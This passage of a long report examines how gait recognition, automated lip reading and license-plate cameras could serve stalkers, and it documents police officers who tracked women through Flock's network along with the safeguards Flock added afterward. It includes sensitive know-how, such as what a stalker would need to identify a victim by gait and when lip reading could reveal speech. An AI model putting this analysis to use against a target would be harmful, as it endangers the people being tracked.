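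The researchers filmed from the ground and from a third floor, nine to ten meters up. They moved the ground camera between the two sessions but left the third-floor camera in place. For the gait test, the gallery held one normal walk per person, and every query came from the second session. A query and its matching gallery clip always showed the person walking in different directions relative to the camera, so a system might have to match a front view with a side view. Everyone in the queries was also among the 70 people in the gallery, so a random guess would be right 1.4% of the time.

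Komaty and colleagues used four existing models as their developers had released them, with no further training. The table shows average rank-1 accuracy.

| Model | Training data | Third floor, normal | Third floor, new jacket | Ground, normal | Ground, new jacket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaitBase | GREW | 26.8% | 24.0% | 21.0% | 15.9% |
| DeepGaitV2 | GREW | 24.5% | 21.0% | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| GaitGL | CASIA-B | 12.3% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
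| BiggerGait | CCPG | 8.8% | 10.7% | 3.2% | 3.9% |

All four models did better than chance, but none would be very useful for finding someone. BiggerGait did worst, although it recognized about 90% of people in new outfits on CCPG. It learns from color video, and Komaty and colleagues attribute its poor result to differences between CCPG's images and their own. The other three models benefited from using silhouettes, which vary less from one collection to the next. The two trained on GREW, which was recorded with hundreds of cameras, did best.

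Komaty and colleagues also point to lost detail in distant limbs and the changed camera position. Three of the four models did worse from the ground, where the camera had moved. The fourth, DeepGaitV2, did better there, so the camera move can't be the whole explanation.

It is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to distance, because the study did not test the same people's gait at close range or retrain any model on long-range footage. DPAGait falls to similar scores when it is trained on one ordinary collection and tested on another, though there it has to search among far more people. Unfamiliar footage may therefore account for a large part of the result, and training on similar recordings could improve it considerably, but suitable data is scarce. *Walking Further* (2026) introduces another long-range collection, with 101 people filmed at 10 to 50 meters, 31 of them both by day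 and at night.

Face recognition at a distance can depend heavily on the lens. At 100 meters without zoom, a face was about 18 by 22 pixels. From the ground, the best face models accepted roughly 80% of true matches after combining 40 frames, but from the third floor all of them performed close to chance. With a zoom lens at the same distance, they missed fewer than 2% of true matches. However, the volunteers had stopped and turned toward the zoom camera, which a person walking down a street wouldn't do. Still, gait adds little when the face is clearly visible.

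### BRIAR, the US government's benchmark

The American government has paid for much larger tests through BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025), the program began in November 2021 and was to last 48 months. It aims to identify people from more than 300 meters away, and from watchtowers and drones, by combining face, gait and body shape. The intended uses include counterterrorism and border security.

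The BRIAR recordings cover distances of up to 1,000 meters. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* gives results for FarSight, a system from a team led by Michigan State University, one of the program's two main contractors. FarSight searched for 424 people in two galleries of about 880 people each, using clips filmed from long distances or high angles. In the table, "top 20" is the share of searches with the right person among the first twenty results. "Missed" is the share of people in the gallery the system fails to identify when its threshold allows a false match in 1% of searches for people outside the gallery.

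| Method | Face unusable: top 20 | Face unusable: missed | Face visible: top 20 | Face visible: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.9% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Gait | 90.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | 79.1% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| All three | 91.0% | 69.3% | 95.5% | 44.9% |

*AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk before they recognize your face* (Vargas, 2026) presents gait as a long-range signal for cases where faces are blurry, hidden or too small. FarSight's results are the best evidence that gait can work in such cases. When the face was unusable, gait recognition put the right person in the top twenty more than twice as often as face recognition did.

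But gait was much better at producing a shortlist than at confirming an identity. When the system also had to reject strangers, gait alone missed more than three quarters of the people it should have found. Even with a visible face and all three methods combined, the system missed 45%. The FarSight team had already trained the gait model to handle people outside the gallery. In a separate test, that training reduced the share it missed only from 79.7% to 77.4%.

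FarSight's gait results look far better than those in GaitFace, but the conditions were easier in several ways. Its developers trained it on footage of 3,194 other people from the same program. The gallery contained good indoor recordings from several angles, and a search succeeded if the right person ranked anywhere in the top twenty, which is easier than ranking first. The images were probably sharper too, with 15 to 100 pixels between the eyes, compared with about four in GaitFace at 100 meters without zoom. Under such conditions, distance itself reduces accuracy only slightly. In an earlier version of the system, *FarSight* (2023), gait searches placed the right person in the top twenty 75% of the time at close range and 71% at 500 meters.

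The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested FarSight independently in 2025, using one frontal photograph of each person. FarSight missed 32%, while two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The test evaluated face recognition, so it doesn't confirm the gait results. Researchers still use the recordings. *TransFIRA+* (2026), for example, tests face and body matching on a BRIAR set with 615 people. Access to the recordings is heavily restricted, so a private person could not use them to train a model.

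### Gait in police work and in stalking

Police have used gait to identify suspects, but not always with recognition software. In October 2026, Indian police arrested a 35-year-old man for allegedly attacking an 82-year-old woman in her home. *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that they identified him by analyzing his walk in footage from more than 80 cameras, and that they also used unspecified AI tools. It doesn't say that software matched his gait, so officers may have compared the recordings by eye. The man had not been convicted at the time of the report.

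A stalker who wanted to do this automatically would need a video of the victim walking, with most of her body in view. A former partner might have one on his phone, and someone fixated on a stranger could film her in the street. But one clip from one angle would be a poor query, more like GaitFace's single recording per person than BRIAR's indoor sessions. A match would be even less likely if the victim wore a long coat in the video and wears jeans now.

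He would then need footage from the places she might go. Researchers publish much of the software, but access to cameras is an obstacle, as it is with re-ID. Someone with a login to a large camera network could also collect recent clips of the victim from the same cameras he would later use to search for her, which would remove much of the difficulty with unfamiliar angles and lighting.

Finally, he would need a threshold that rejects passers-by. Because he is looking for one person, the most relevant BRIAR result is for comparing two recordings directly. With the face unusable and a false match rate of 0.1%, FarSight's gait model accepted 61.2% of true matches. Even at the 80% assumed in the earlier camera network example, false alerts outnumbered true ones by about 25 to 1.

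This obstacle is shrinking. On the same test, the previous version of FarSight accepted only 17.7% of true matches by gait.

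## Reading speech from silent video

Automated lip reading turns silent video of someone speaking into text. It reveals what she says, whereas matching her face, clothes or walk can show where she has been. Lip reading can help a stalker only if a camera already films her closely enough to show her lips moving. The best models now get about seven words in eight right on television programs and public talks. On ordinary video calls, the models in a broad 2026 test made about as many errors as there were words, or more.

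### From lip movements to text

Researchers call the task visual speech recognition. *Sub-word Level Lip Reading With Visual Attention* (Prajwal, Afouras and Zisserman, 2021) describes an Oxford system whose main steps most later systems share.

The software finds and tracks the speaker's face, then crops each frame to a square around the mouth, usually 96 by 96 pixels. A neural network processes five frames at a time, a fifth of a second of video, and computes features that describe the mouth's shape and movement. The Oxford system then weights each part of the crop by how much it helps in recognizing speech. In practice, it puts most of the weight on the lips, even when the speaker turns her head. The result is one list of numbers per frame.

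A second network, the decoder, turns this sequence into text. It writes one piece of a word at a time, and each choice depends on both the video and the text so far. It also keeps several candidate sentences. A separate language model, trained only on text, then helps to choose between them:

score = α log *p*(*s* | *x*) + (1 − α) log *p*_LM(*s*)

Here *p*(*s* | *x*) is the probability of the sentence *s* given the video *x*, and *p*_LM(*s*) is how likely the sentence is as English. Prajwal and colleagues set α to 0.7 for television clips. Suppose one sentence has a probability of 0.2 given the video and 0.001 under the language model, while another has 0.1 and 0.01. Their scores are −3.2 and −3.0, so the system chooses the second sentence, although the first is twice as likely given the video.

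Silent footage has no soundtrack to show when someone is talking, so the Oxford team also built a speech detector. It scored a mean average precision of 88% on movies but sometimes mistook crying or laughing for speech.

### Sounds that look the same

English has about 40 distinct sounds but only 10 to 13 distinguishable mouth shapes, according to Yeo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition*. The sounds *p*, *b* and *m* all begin with closed lips, so "pat", "bat" and "mat" look nearly identical. *K* and *g* are hard to tell apart because the tongue makes them at the back of the mouth.

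Context often shows which of two words that look alike on the lips was spoken. Someone who wipes her feet probably does so on a mat. But she could leave either a bat or a mat by the door, and no language model can determine which from that sentence alone. Teng, Zhang and Saitoh (2026), in *Head-Pose-Aware Visual Speech Recognition with FiLM Modulation*, therefore try to extract more information from the image by giving the network the angle of the head, because a partly turned face can show the outline of the lips and the depth of the mouth better than a frontal one.

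The order in which a system writes words also affects its accuracy. Most decoders work from left to right and cannot go back, so an early mistake stays in the sentence. In an example from Yeo and colleagues, a left-to-right decoder began with "sage vision" and then correctly transcribed the rest, which was about political writing. Their system first fills in the words it is most confident about, anywhere in the sentence. It left the difficult opening until most of the sentence was filled in, then correctly read it as "science fiction". With the same visual encoder and a closely related language model, this approach reduced the word error rate on a standard test from 24.9% to 21.9%. It still confused "harvest" with "harvested", since both fit the lip movements and the sentence.

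When the visual evidence is weak, the decoder can produce text that has little to do with what the person said. One model transcribed the command "lay white in c 1 again" as "please wine i'll see what". Another model transcribed the word "gondola" as "you are not alone". A reader can see that a face is blurred but may have no way to tell that a fluent sentence is wrong.

### Word error rate

Researchers measure these mistakes with the word error rate:

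word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the system replaced with others, *D* the number it missed, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the person spoke. Suppose someone says "she went back to the bus" and the system writes "so she went pack to bus". It has added "so", replaced "back" and missed "the", which makes three errors in six spoken words, an error rate of 50%.

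The rate can exceed 100% because a system can add any number of words. If a person says only "yeah" and the transcript reads "you are here", the system has replaced one word and added two, which makes three errors for one spoken word, or 300%.

Word error rate counts all words equally, so it is a rough guide to what an eavesdropper would learn. A transcript with a 20% error rate may contain every important word, or it may be missing a name and address.

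### Results on television and TED talks

The two standard English collections are LRS2, about 224 hours of BBC programs such as *Countryfile* and *Top Gear*, and LRS3, about 439 hours of TED and TEDx talks. The clips show the speaker's head at 224 by 224 pixels and 25 frames per second. Each test set lasts less than an hour.

The table shows word error rates for video without sound. The rates come from comparisons by Prajwal and colleagues and from those in *Pay Attention to CTC* (2026), which introduces USR 2.0.

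| System | Hours of training video | LRS2 | LRS3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM-seq2seq (2018) | 1,637 | 48.3% | 58.9% |
| Oxford system (2021) | 2,676 | 22.6% | 30.7% |
| Auto-AVSR (2023) | 3,448 | 14.6% | 19.1% |
| Google's LP Conformer (2024) | 100,000 | not reported | 12.8% |
| USR 2.0 (2026) | 3,305 | 12.6% | 17.6% |

Much of the progress comes from training on more video. USR 2.0 had human or existing transcripts for only 656 hours of its training video. For the rest, one copy of the model wrote transcripts with the help of the sound, and another learned to produce the same text from the lips alone. Almost any video of a person talking can therefore be used for training.

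Some low published error rates don't reflect real use. *Phoneme-Level Visual Speech Recognition via Point-Visual Fusion and Language Model Reconstruction* (Teng, Zhang and Saitoh, 2025) reported error rates of 16.0% on LRS2 and 20.3% on LRS3. The test gave the decoder the correct preceding output at every step, which nobody would have for an unknown conversation. When the researchers retested the system without this help in 2026, its error rates were 26.9% and 38.7%.

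### Results on other recordings

Low error rates on broadcasts don't carry over to other speech. *AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) tested three publicly released models on six collections without further training. The table gives their word error rates without sound.

| Recordings | Auto-AVSR | AV-HuBERT | Llama-AVSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRS3: TED talks | 19.1% | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| LRS2: BBC television | 14.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% |
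| TCD-TIMIT: professional lipspeakers reading sentences | 25.9% | 38.7% | 43.9% |
| TCD-TIMIT: volunteers reading sentences | 45.6% | 63.7% | 88.0% |
| GRID: six-word commands | 66.5% | 83.8% | 116.4% |
| LombardGrid: commands, filmed from the front | 64.9% | 87.1% | 111.0% |
| LombardGrid: commands, filmed from the side | 92.5% | 102.5% | 180.6% |
| RoomReader: Zoom conversations | 110.1% | 92.5% | 311.5% |

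GRID looks as if it should be easy. Its 34 speakers face the camera and read commands such as "place green at B 4 now". But the models learned from ordinary English sentences, and context is little help in guessing a random letter and number. (Jain and Harte also give a second figure for AV-HuBERT on GRID, 88.5%.)

The lip movements in these recordings carry enough information for a model trained on their format to read them accurately. *NAVIR* (2026) lists systems trained on GRID with error rates of 2% to 5%, although the error rate of one, LipNet, rose from 4.8% to 11.4% on speakers it hadn't seen before. Those systems choose among very few words, so their accuracy wouldn't carry over to a private conversation. But the gap shows that a model adapted to a particular person and subject could do much better than a general one.

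RoomReader, which records 118 people in unscripted online tutorials, is the closest of the six datasets to everyday talk. The speakers interrupt themselves, look away from the camera and often say only a word or two. Llama-AVSR, which uses a large language model as its decoder, transcribed remarks like "yeah" as long, unrelated sentences, which explains its error rate of 311.5%. Short remarks are only part of the problem, because Auto-AVSR still had an error rate of 105% on clips of two seconds or more.

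More training data of the same kind may not fix the high error rate on RoomReader. When Auto-AVSR's training video roughly doubled, from 1,759 to 3,448 hours, its error rate fell from 31.1% to 19.1% on LRS3 but only from 113.2% to 110.1% on RoomReader.

AVSRBench did not include USR 2.0, which may be more robust. USR 2.0 has an error rate of 38.5% on WildVSR, which has more varied head angles, lighting and backgrounds than LRS3. The Oxford system's error rate on WildVSR is 68.7%. That is a large improvement in five years, but 38.5% is still more than twice USR 2.0's error rate on TED talks.

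### Comparison with human lip readers

People are also poor at reading isolated words from the lips. *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) compared models with 410 native English speakers who guessed single words from silent clips. At least ten people tried to identify each of the 2,189 words. The study doesn't describe these viewers as trained lip readers, so an expert might do better.

| Lip reader | Word error rate |
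|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR, larger version | 65% |
| Human viewers | 83% |
| AV-HuBERT | 96% |
| Auto-AVSR, smaller version | 111% |
| VSP-LLM | 198% |

Only one of the four models beat the human viewers. The test is somewhat unfair to the models because they were trained on sentences and sometimes gave several words when shown only one. Three of the four were better than people at identifying individual sounds and mouth shapes, so many of their mistakes came later, in turning those sounds into a word.

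Jain and Harte also built a program that used no video. Given the correct first three sounds of each word, it correctly guessed 41% of the words, compared with 17% for the human viewers. The program had an advantage because nobody can lip-read three sounds without error, but the result shows how much of the task is guessing from partial information. Their earlier paper, *From Hype to Insight* (2025), suggests that adding large language models to lip-reading systems may mainly improve this guessing.

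The models' errors depended more on how rare a word was in the training data than on how hard it was for people to lip-read. That could be a serious weakness for an eavesdropper, because the words a stalker would most want, such as surnames, street names and the names of small towns, are often rare. But a stalker may already know some of these names and could correct a garbled one that a stranger would miss.

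### The low-risk argument and security cameras

When Prajwal and colleagues argued in 2021 for releasing their code and models publicly, they called eavesdropping through security cameras "very low risk". Their system worked well on professional, well-lit video with a high resolution and frame rate, in which the speakers knew about the camera and mostly faced it. They wrote that security cameras usually have much lower resolution and frame rates and film from unusual angles. They cited earlier studies in which each of these problems made lip reading much worse.

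Whether resolution prevents lip reading depends on the camera and how close it is. If the 224-pixel square in a benchmark clip covers 30 centimeters around the speaker's head, matching that detail takes about 750 pixels per meter. An ordinary high-definition camera, 1,920 pixels wide, provides this only if its view is no more than about 2.6 meters across. For a 4K camera, the limit is about 5 meters. A good camera over a shop counter or in a small office could therefore film lips in enough detail, but one covering a street could not. A zoom lens would help, though someone would have to keep it pointed at the speaker.

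Frame rate is less of an obstacle than it was, because ordinary phone video runs at 30 frames per second, above the rate in the benchmarks, but blur remains a problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *GLip* that their system's error rate on the LRS3 test clips was 30% overall, 44% on the blurriest clips, and 35% when a hand or another object partly covered the lower face.

Side views are less of an obstacle than the Oxford team suggested, at least on familiar kinds of speech. Teng and colleagues measured head angle in every frame and found that speakers had turned more than 30 degrees to the side in 27% of LRS2 and 35% of LRS3. The GLip system's error rate was 31% on LRS3 clips with the head turned 60 to 90 degrees, almost the same as its average. In AVSRBench, a 30-degree turn added less than three percentage points to every model's error rate. A full profile added much more,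 with Auto-AVSR's error rate on LombardGrid rising from 65% to 93%.

The LRS2 and LRS3 benchmarks contain few faces filmed from above, as they would be by a security camera on a ceiling. In more than 85% of frames, the head tilts up or down by less than 15 degrees.

The part of the argument about cooperative speakers has held up best. On TCD-TIMIT, Auto-AVSR made errors in 26% of the words spoken by three professional lipspeakers, who are trained to articulate clearly for people with hearing loss, and in 43% of the words spoken by ordinary women reading the same sentences. The RoomReader speakers sat close to their own webcams and knew they were on video, and the models still failed. Better security cameras alone would not fix this, because the difficulty comes from how people talk as well as how clearly they appear on video.

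Even professional footage can be very hard to lip-read. Wang and colleagues tested their system on clips from 20 Chinese films with varied lighting, angles and obstructions. In its transcripts, 85% of the characters were wrong, compared with 92% for a simpler baseline.

All of these results come from laboratory tests on existing recordings, none of which came from security cameras. They support the Oxford conclusion for a camera that happens to record a conversation in public, but are less reassuring about a person who chooses one target, films her at close range and can try again the next day.

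### Filling gaps in a recording

Lip reading may help a stalker more when a video has poor sound than when it has none. *Pay Attention to CTC* tested a small version of USR 2.0 on LRS3 clips with other voices added in the background. When the noise was as loud as the speaker, the word error rate was 44% from sound alone and 14% from sound and lips together. A phone video taken from the next table in a noisy café might therefore reveal more speech than its soundtrack alone. However, the clips came from TED talks, and in AVSRBench adding video to clear sound often made the results worse.

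*Read My Lips* (2026) describes a system for recordings with missing speech. A lip reader proposes up to ten versions of the silent passage, and a language model combines these with the audible words. A video and audio generator can then recreate the missing speech in the speaker's own voice, in time with her lips. This could restore a damaged interview, but it could also make a wrong guess sound like something she really said, and a partner who already suspects an affair may believe it.

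Whether or not eavesdropping law covers silent video, a stalker has few practical opportunities to use lip reading. Someone who controls a camera in a shared home can often just listen, because many home cameras record sound. Lip reading is more useful when a camera has a clear view but no usable audio, such as through a window or across a loud room. Even then, the stalker must already know where the victim is and have a camera on her face. The transcript could help him find her again if she mentions where she is going next and the model gets the name of the place right.

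## Police officers who stalked people with license-plate cameras

A plate reader is a camera system that reads license plates and stores the time and place of each sighting. Unlike lip reading, it can often show a stalker where the victim is. In the United States, police officers have used plate readers to follow wives, former girlfriends and women they had met once, and courts have convicted several of the officers. This is the best-documented use of networked cameras for stalking. Like the Verkada employees, the officers already had access to cameras and a searchable database through their jobs.

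### From single sightings to a movement history

The camera photographs a passing vehicle, and software finds the plate in the picture and turns it into text. The Washington Post's August 2026 investigation, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, reports that Flock Safety's main camera can read the plate of a speeding car at night or in heavy rain. The system stores each reading with its time and location.

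A single reading shows where a car was at one moment, but a search for the plate returns every stored reading of that car, which together form a partial record of the driver's movements. In Kansas, a police lieutenant's former wife told investigators that he had described the restaurant where she had just celebrated her birthday and the day care center whose location she had hidden from him. He pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking and received 18 months of probation.

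Flock says its more than 120,000 automated license plate reader (ALPR) cameras make 20 billion scans a month. Police departments can share their cameras with agencies in other cities and states, so one search can reach far beyond the officer's own town. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) describes a Texas deputy's search for one woman that covered 83,000 Flock cameras. Flock's system lets an officer type in a plate number and see the results without a warrant.

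An officer can also put a plate on a "hot list" and receive a notification whenever a camera detects it, which shows where the car is now as well as where it has been. In Florida, according to a police report and dashboard video, a deputy nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop a woman whose plate he had added to a hot list in Guardian, a competing system. He had met her while working security on the set of a television production. Police arrested him in March 2026 for unauthorized computer access.

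The other function, which Flock calls a "vehicle fingerprint", finds cars by their appearance, for example a white minivan with bumper stickers. It could help a stalker who has seen the victim's car but doesn't know the plate number. The results will include other people's white minivans, so this search shares some problems with Flock's FreeForm search for people.

### Why a plate is easier to match than a body

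Unlike body or gait matching, a plate search needs no similarity threshold, because it checks whether two short strings of characters are identical. Seven characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits allow 36⁷ combinations, about 78 billion. States use only some of these, and two states may issue the same plate, but cars with identical plates will rarely pass the same cameras. In the earlier example, body matching returned about 100 false matches from 100,000 sightings, while an exact plate search would return almost none.

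The software sometimes misreads plates. The company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, reports fewer than 9 errors per million alerts in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026). But in Roseville, California, misread plates caused 71% of 1,427 alerts over two years, according to the Institute for Justice's database. The Roseville entry dates from January 2023, and the software may have improved since. However, Langley's figure includes only reported errors, which could be a small part of the total.

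Misread plates have led police to stop innocent drivers at gunpoint, but they hardly hinder a stalker. If a camera misreads the victim's plate, he loses one sighting out of many. If it misreads a stranger's plate as hers, he can see from the photograph that it's the wrong car.

The system's main limitation is that it tracks the car, regardless of who is driving. It cannot track a woman who takes the bus, and some women in the Washington Post's investigation began driving relatives' cars for this reason.

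### The Post and Institute for Justice counts

The Washington Post found at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 of these cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had targeted a wife, girlfriend or ex, an ex's new partner, or a woman he wanted to meet. In others, they didn't specify the target. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases, but Flock is the most prominent supplier, so this doesn't show that its product is easier to misuse than its competitors'.

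The Post's count of police department employees charged or accused rose quickly. Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026) quotes the Post's September figure of at least 100.

The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, keeps a larger and newer list of cases from news reports and public records, which it announced in *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). It keeps a separate list of cases involving romantic interests in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026). The table compares the counts.

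| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | August | Officers charged or accused | at least 50 |
| Washington Post, quoted by Slashdot | September | Police employees charged or accused | at least 100 |
| Institute for Justice | August 12 | Incidents of all kinds | more than 140 |
| Institute for Justice | September 2 | Incidents of all kinds | 197 |
| Institute for Justice | October 15 | Incidents of all kinds | 279 |
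| Institute for Justice | November | Romantic stalking cases | about 90 |

About 80 of the 279 entries come under stalking, which the institute defines as tracking a current, former or prospective partner, a romantic rival or a family member. The others include misread plates, improper sharing with immigration authorities and officers who looked up their own cars. The institute's definition is broader than the legal offense, because a few lookups of a wife's car would qualify. Some entries in the vaguer category of "non-law-enforcement use" may well be stalking too, including those for officers who searched for one plate hundreds of times for reasons the police haven't disclosed.

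Each entry's date is when the misuse began or, if that isn't known, when someone first reported it publicly, so the list can't show whether misuse is rising. Some dates are also wrong. The October copy dates a case from Sharonville, Ohio, to December 2026, which was still in the future. It dates a case from Jackson County, Indiana, to December 2025, although the entry describes searches from January to August 2026.

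Entries also change as more facts emerge. The September copy dated a case from Revere, Massachusetts, to September 2026 and described an officer looking up a woman he had a restraining order against. By October, the entry gave the date as August 2025 and described him tracking a former girlfriend, who had complained to the police.

The two counts are not independent, because the Institute for Justice first compiled some of the Post's cases. The institute is suing two cities over plate readers and wants courts to require warrants, so it has a reason to look hard for abuse. Still, most entries name the officer and the department and link to an original source, so readers can check them.

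Even the largest count is small compared with the 3.4 million Americans who were stalked in 2019 or Flock's 140,000 active users. A hundred officers would be one user in 1,400. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, called the problem "truly a nonissue". But the count includes only people who were caught, and nobody knows how many were not.

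### A police chief in Georgia

The most extensively reported case involves the police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta. He and his girlfriend broke up in late 2023, but he kept texting her about where she had been, sometimes within minutes of her being there. She put up cameras around her home and asked mechanics three times to check her car for trackers. They found none, because he was tracking her through license-plate cameras beside public roads.

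In July 2024, he told her by text that he had used a Flock camera, after she pressed him. He called it a lapse in judgment and promised not to do it again. Months later, she heard on the local news about Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs released as public records. The logs recorded roughly 600 lookups of her plate and her teenage daughter's. He had searched for her car over about 13 months, sometimes dozens of times a week, and often between midnight and 4 a.m.

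She asked for a restraining order in August 2025. The judge called the chief's conduct "concerning" but refused the order because the woman had no evidence to support her current allegations. The evidence was in the search logs, but she couldn't get a current copy and didn't feel safe asking the agency her ex-boyfriend ran. At the judge's suggestion, she went to the sheriff's office, which passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation.

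State agents arrested him that November on charges of stalking, harassment and plate-reader misuse, and said he had targeted several people. He died in April 2026, before trial, so no court decided whether he was guilty.

Langley has cited a similar case as evidence that the safeguards work, because investigators used Flock's audit logs. In this case, the logs helped establish what had happened, but they had been recording the searches for a year before anyone acted on them, and the investigation began because the victim complained.

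### A deputy in California

A former sheriff's deputy in Riverside County received a much heavier punishment. A jury convicted him of 10 charges, including stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Prosecutors said he had spent months stalking and humiliating his former fiancée, and that he had followed her around town and hidden a camera in her roommate's bathroom.

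The plate reader appears to have been a small part of this. His lawyer told the Washington Post that the issue was a photograph he had taken of the license plate of a man who drove away from a bar with her, and that he had been concerned for her safety. The Institute for Justice describes the target as one of her friends. The six-year sentence covers the whole campaign, so it is a poor guide to what a court would impose for plate searches alone.

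The institute also says the deputy ran the search after he was arrested on an allegation of kidnapping his former fiancée. If that order is right, his login still worked while police were already investigating him. Neither account credits an audit with finding the search, which seems to have been discovered during the wider criminal case.

### The Idaho gap

In Jerome County, Idaho, the sheriff searched for his wife's car hundreds of times, according to the Institute for Justice. The misuse came to official attention when a prosecutor complained about him to the state attorney general. The sheriff then kept searching for her car several times a day for weeks, his successor told the Washington Post. The sheriff said he was checking the system's reliability. He left office in 2026, more than two years before his term was due to end.

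The attorney general's office did not charge him, citing insufficient proof of a crime in a February 2026 letter. The attorney general later said that his office had no authority to prosecute because misuse of a plate reader isn't a "standalone crime" in Idaho, and that he was working with legislators to close the gap. The Institute for Justice reports in its entry that the attorney general concluded no crime had occurred, which goes further than the letter.

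At least eight states have made plate-reader misuse a crime, according to New York University's Policing Project. One is Georgia, where prosecutors have charged many officers under the state's law. Prosecutors can sometimes bring charges without such a law. Indiana has no statewide law regulating plate readers, but prosecutors in Indianapolis have filed felony charges over their misuse, according to the television station WDRB. Elsewhere, prosecutors have used laws against unauthorized computer access or misconduct in public office. This approach depends on whether a state's general laws cover the misuse, and Idaho's attorney general decided that the laws there did not.

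### How cases come to light

Plate-reader stalking is so well documented largely because every search leaves a record. A stalker who runs a downloaded recognition model on his own computer may leave no record that an outsider can check, so the number of known cases may exaggerate the difference in actual misuse between the two methods.

Search records help limit misuse only if someone reviews them. The Institute for Justice found that internal investigations had uncovered only a few of the romantic stalking cases it identified, and that most emerged after victims reported the officer. Colleagues sometimes noticed the misuse but didn't stop it. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* quotes an affidavit about an officer in Orange City, Florida, whose colleague saw an image of his ex-girlfriend's plate on his screen and warned him to stop. The officer said he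 would. He later pleaded no contest to unauthorized use of computers and received five years of probation and a $618 fine.

Public search logs have helped expose suspected stalking by police officers. In Milwaukee, two people looked up their own plates on the website Have I Been Flocked and found that an officer had searched for them nearly 180 times in two months. Prosecutors charged him with misconduct in public office, and he resigned. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive former partner learned through the site that he, a police officer, had allegedly been tracking her. The department put him on unpaid leave and filed a criminal complaint.

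Reporters have used the same logs to look for plates that one officer searched for repeatedly. According to the Institute for Justice's October database, journalists uncovered at least ten of the cases and audits uncovered at least a dozen. All but two of the audit cases are dated after April 2026, when Flock introduced automatic auditing, so the institute's statement about internal investigations may describe the earlier cases better than the recent ones.

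This kind of outside checking depends on what the police release. Many departments' logs are not public, and those that Flock shares across its network no longer name the officers. A victim may also have to wait months for records, as the woman in Georgia did.

### Case numbers

On August 13, 2026, about a week after the Washington Post published its investigation, Flock announced new safeguards. By the end of the year, one of them will require a case code for every police search. Departments have been able to require codes since July 2025. Officers can bypass the rule in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for an administrator to review.

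A case number lets an auditor check an officer's reason for a search. If an officer searches for his ex-wife's car under the number of a burglary case, the file should show whether she has any connection to it. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the Washington Post that requiring case numbers could "make lying harder and detection easier" in a well-managed department. The reasons officers give now are often useless. One officer in Norfolk, Virginia, repeatedly entered "la la la la". An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that 85% of local searches had a one-word justification and that fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case.

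The weakness is that an officer can lie, and The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* points out that Flock's announcement doesn't make clear what would prevent this. The ACLU (2026) notes that officers got around an earlier filter on search reasons by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe", and that the menu which replaced it gave them a list of acceptable answers. Colwell, in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, told agencies that choosing an offense type had been required for every search since December 2025.

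A police officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, is accused of using a plausible label to hide personal searches. According to a criminal complaint, he admitted looking up a woman's car and labeling the searches as "welfare" checks. An investigator's affidavit alleges that he wanted to know whether the woman, then his girlfriend, had been to an abortion clinic. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that he is accused of making five searches. He has pleaded not guilty.

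### Automatic audits and lockouts

Flock's Audit Assistance feature looks for unusual behavior, such as repeated searches for the same plate or bursts of activity in the middle of the night, and notifies the department's administrator. Flock introduced it as an option in April 2026. About a third of agencies had adopted it by August, and Flock will require the rest to do so by the end of the year. The company won't disclose the exact criteria because it doesn't want officers to learn how to avoid them.

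A lockout would go further by suspending the user's access until an administrator has reviewed the searches. The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* described the lockout as something the company was still considering. But Langley's announcement says Flock will introduce it, and the Associated Press report *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) also includes it among the changes. Langley gives no separate date for the lockout.

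The Georgia chief's searches almost perfectly fit the pattern that the tool is designed to detect. He made hundreds of searches over more than a year, and an automatic lockout might have stopped him within weeks. But in some towns the police chief is also the Flock administrator, so an alert about a chief's own stalking would go to him. A sheriff could have the same power. Langley hopes that mayors and city managers will press for regular audits or supervision by outside agencies, but the new rules don't require either.

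Even a separate auditor may not be reliable. Milwaukee assigned an internal affairs detective to investigate the officer who had searched for the two people. Prosecutors have since charged the detective with misconduct in public office and misuse of a GPS device, alleging that he too used Flock to track someone, and that he put a tracker on the person's car.

The tool is also less suited to cases with few searches. The five lookups alleged in Menasha might not stand out, and the California deputy may have needed only one. A single hot-list entry can produce many sightings, so audits need to cover alerts as well as searches.

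Account security also matters, because an audit would point to the wrong person if an officer used a colleague's login. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used one to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Flock made multi-factor authentication mandatory in August 2026, which should make borrowed logins harder to use, but it wouldn't stop an officer from searching on behalf of someone outside the police. San Jose's police department fired an officer for allegedly tracking a domestic violence victim for her abuser, though prosecutors did not charge the officer.

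### Seven-day retention

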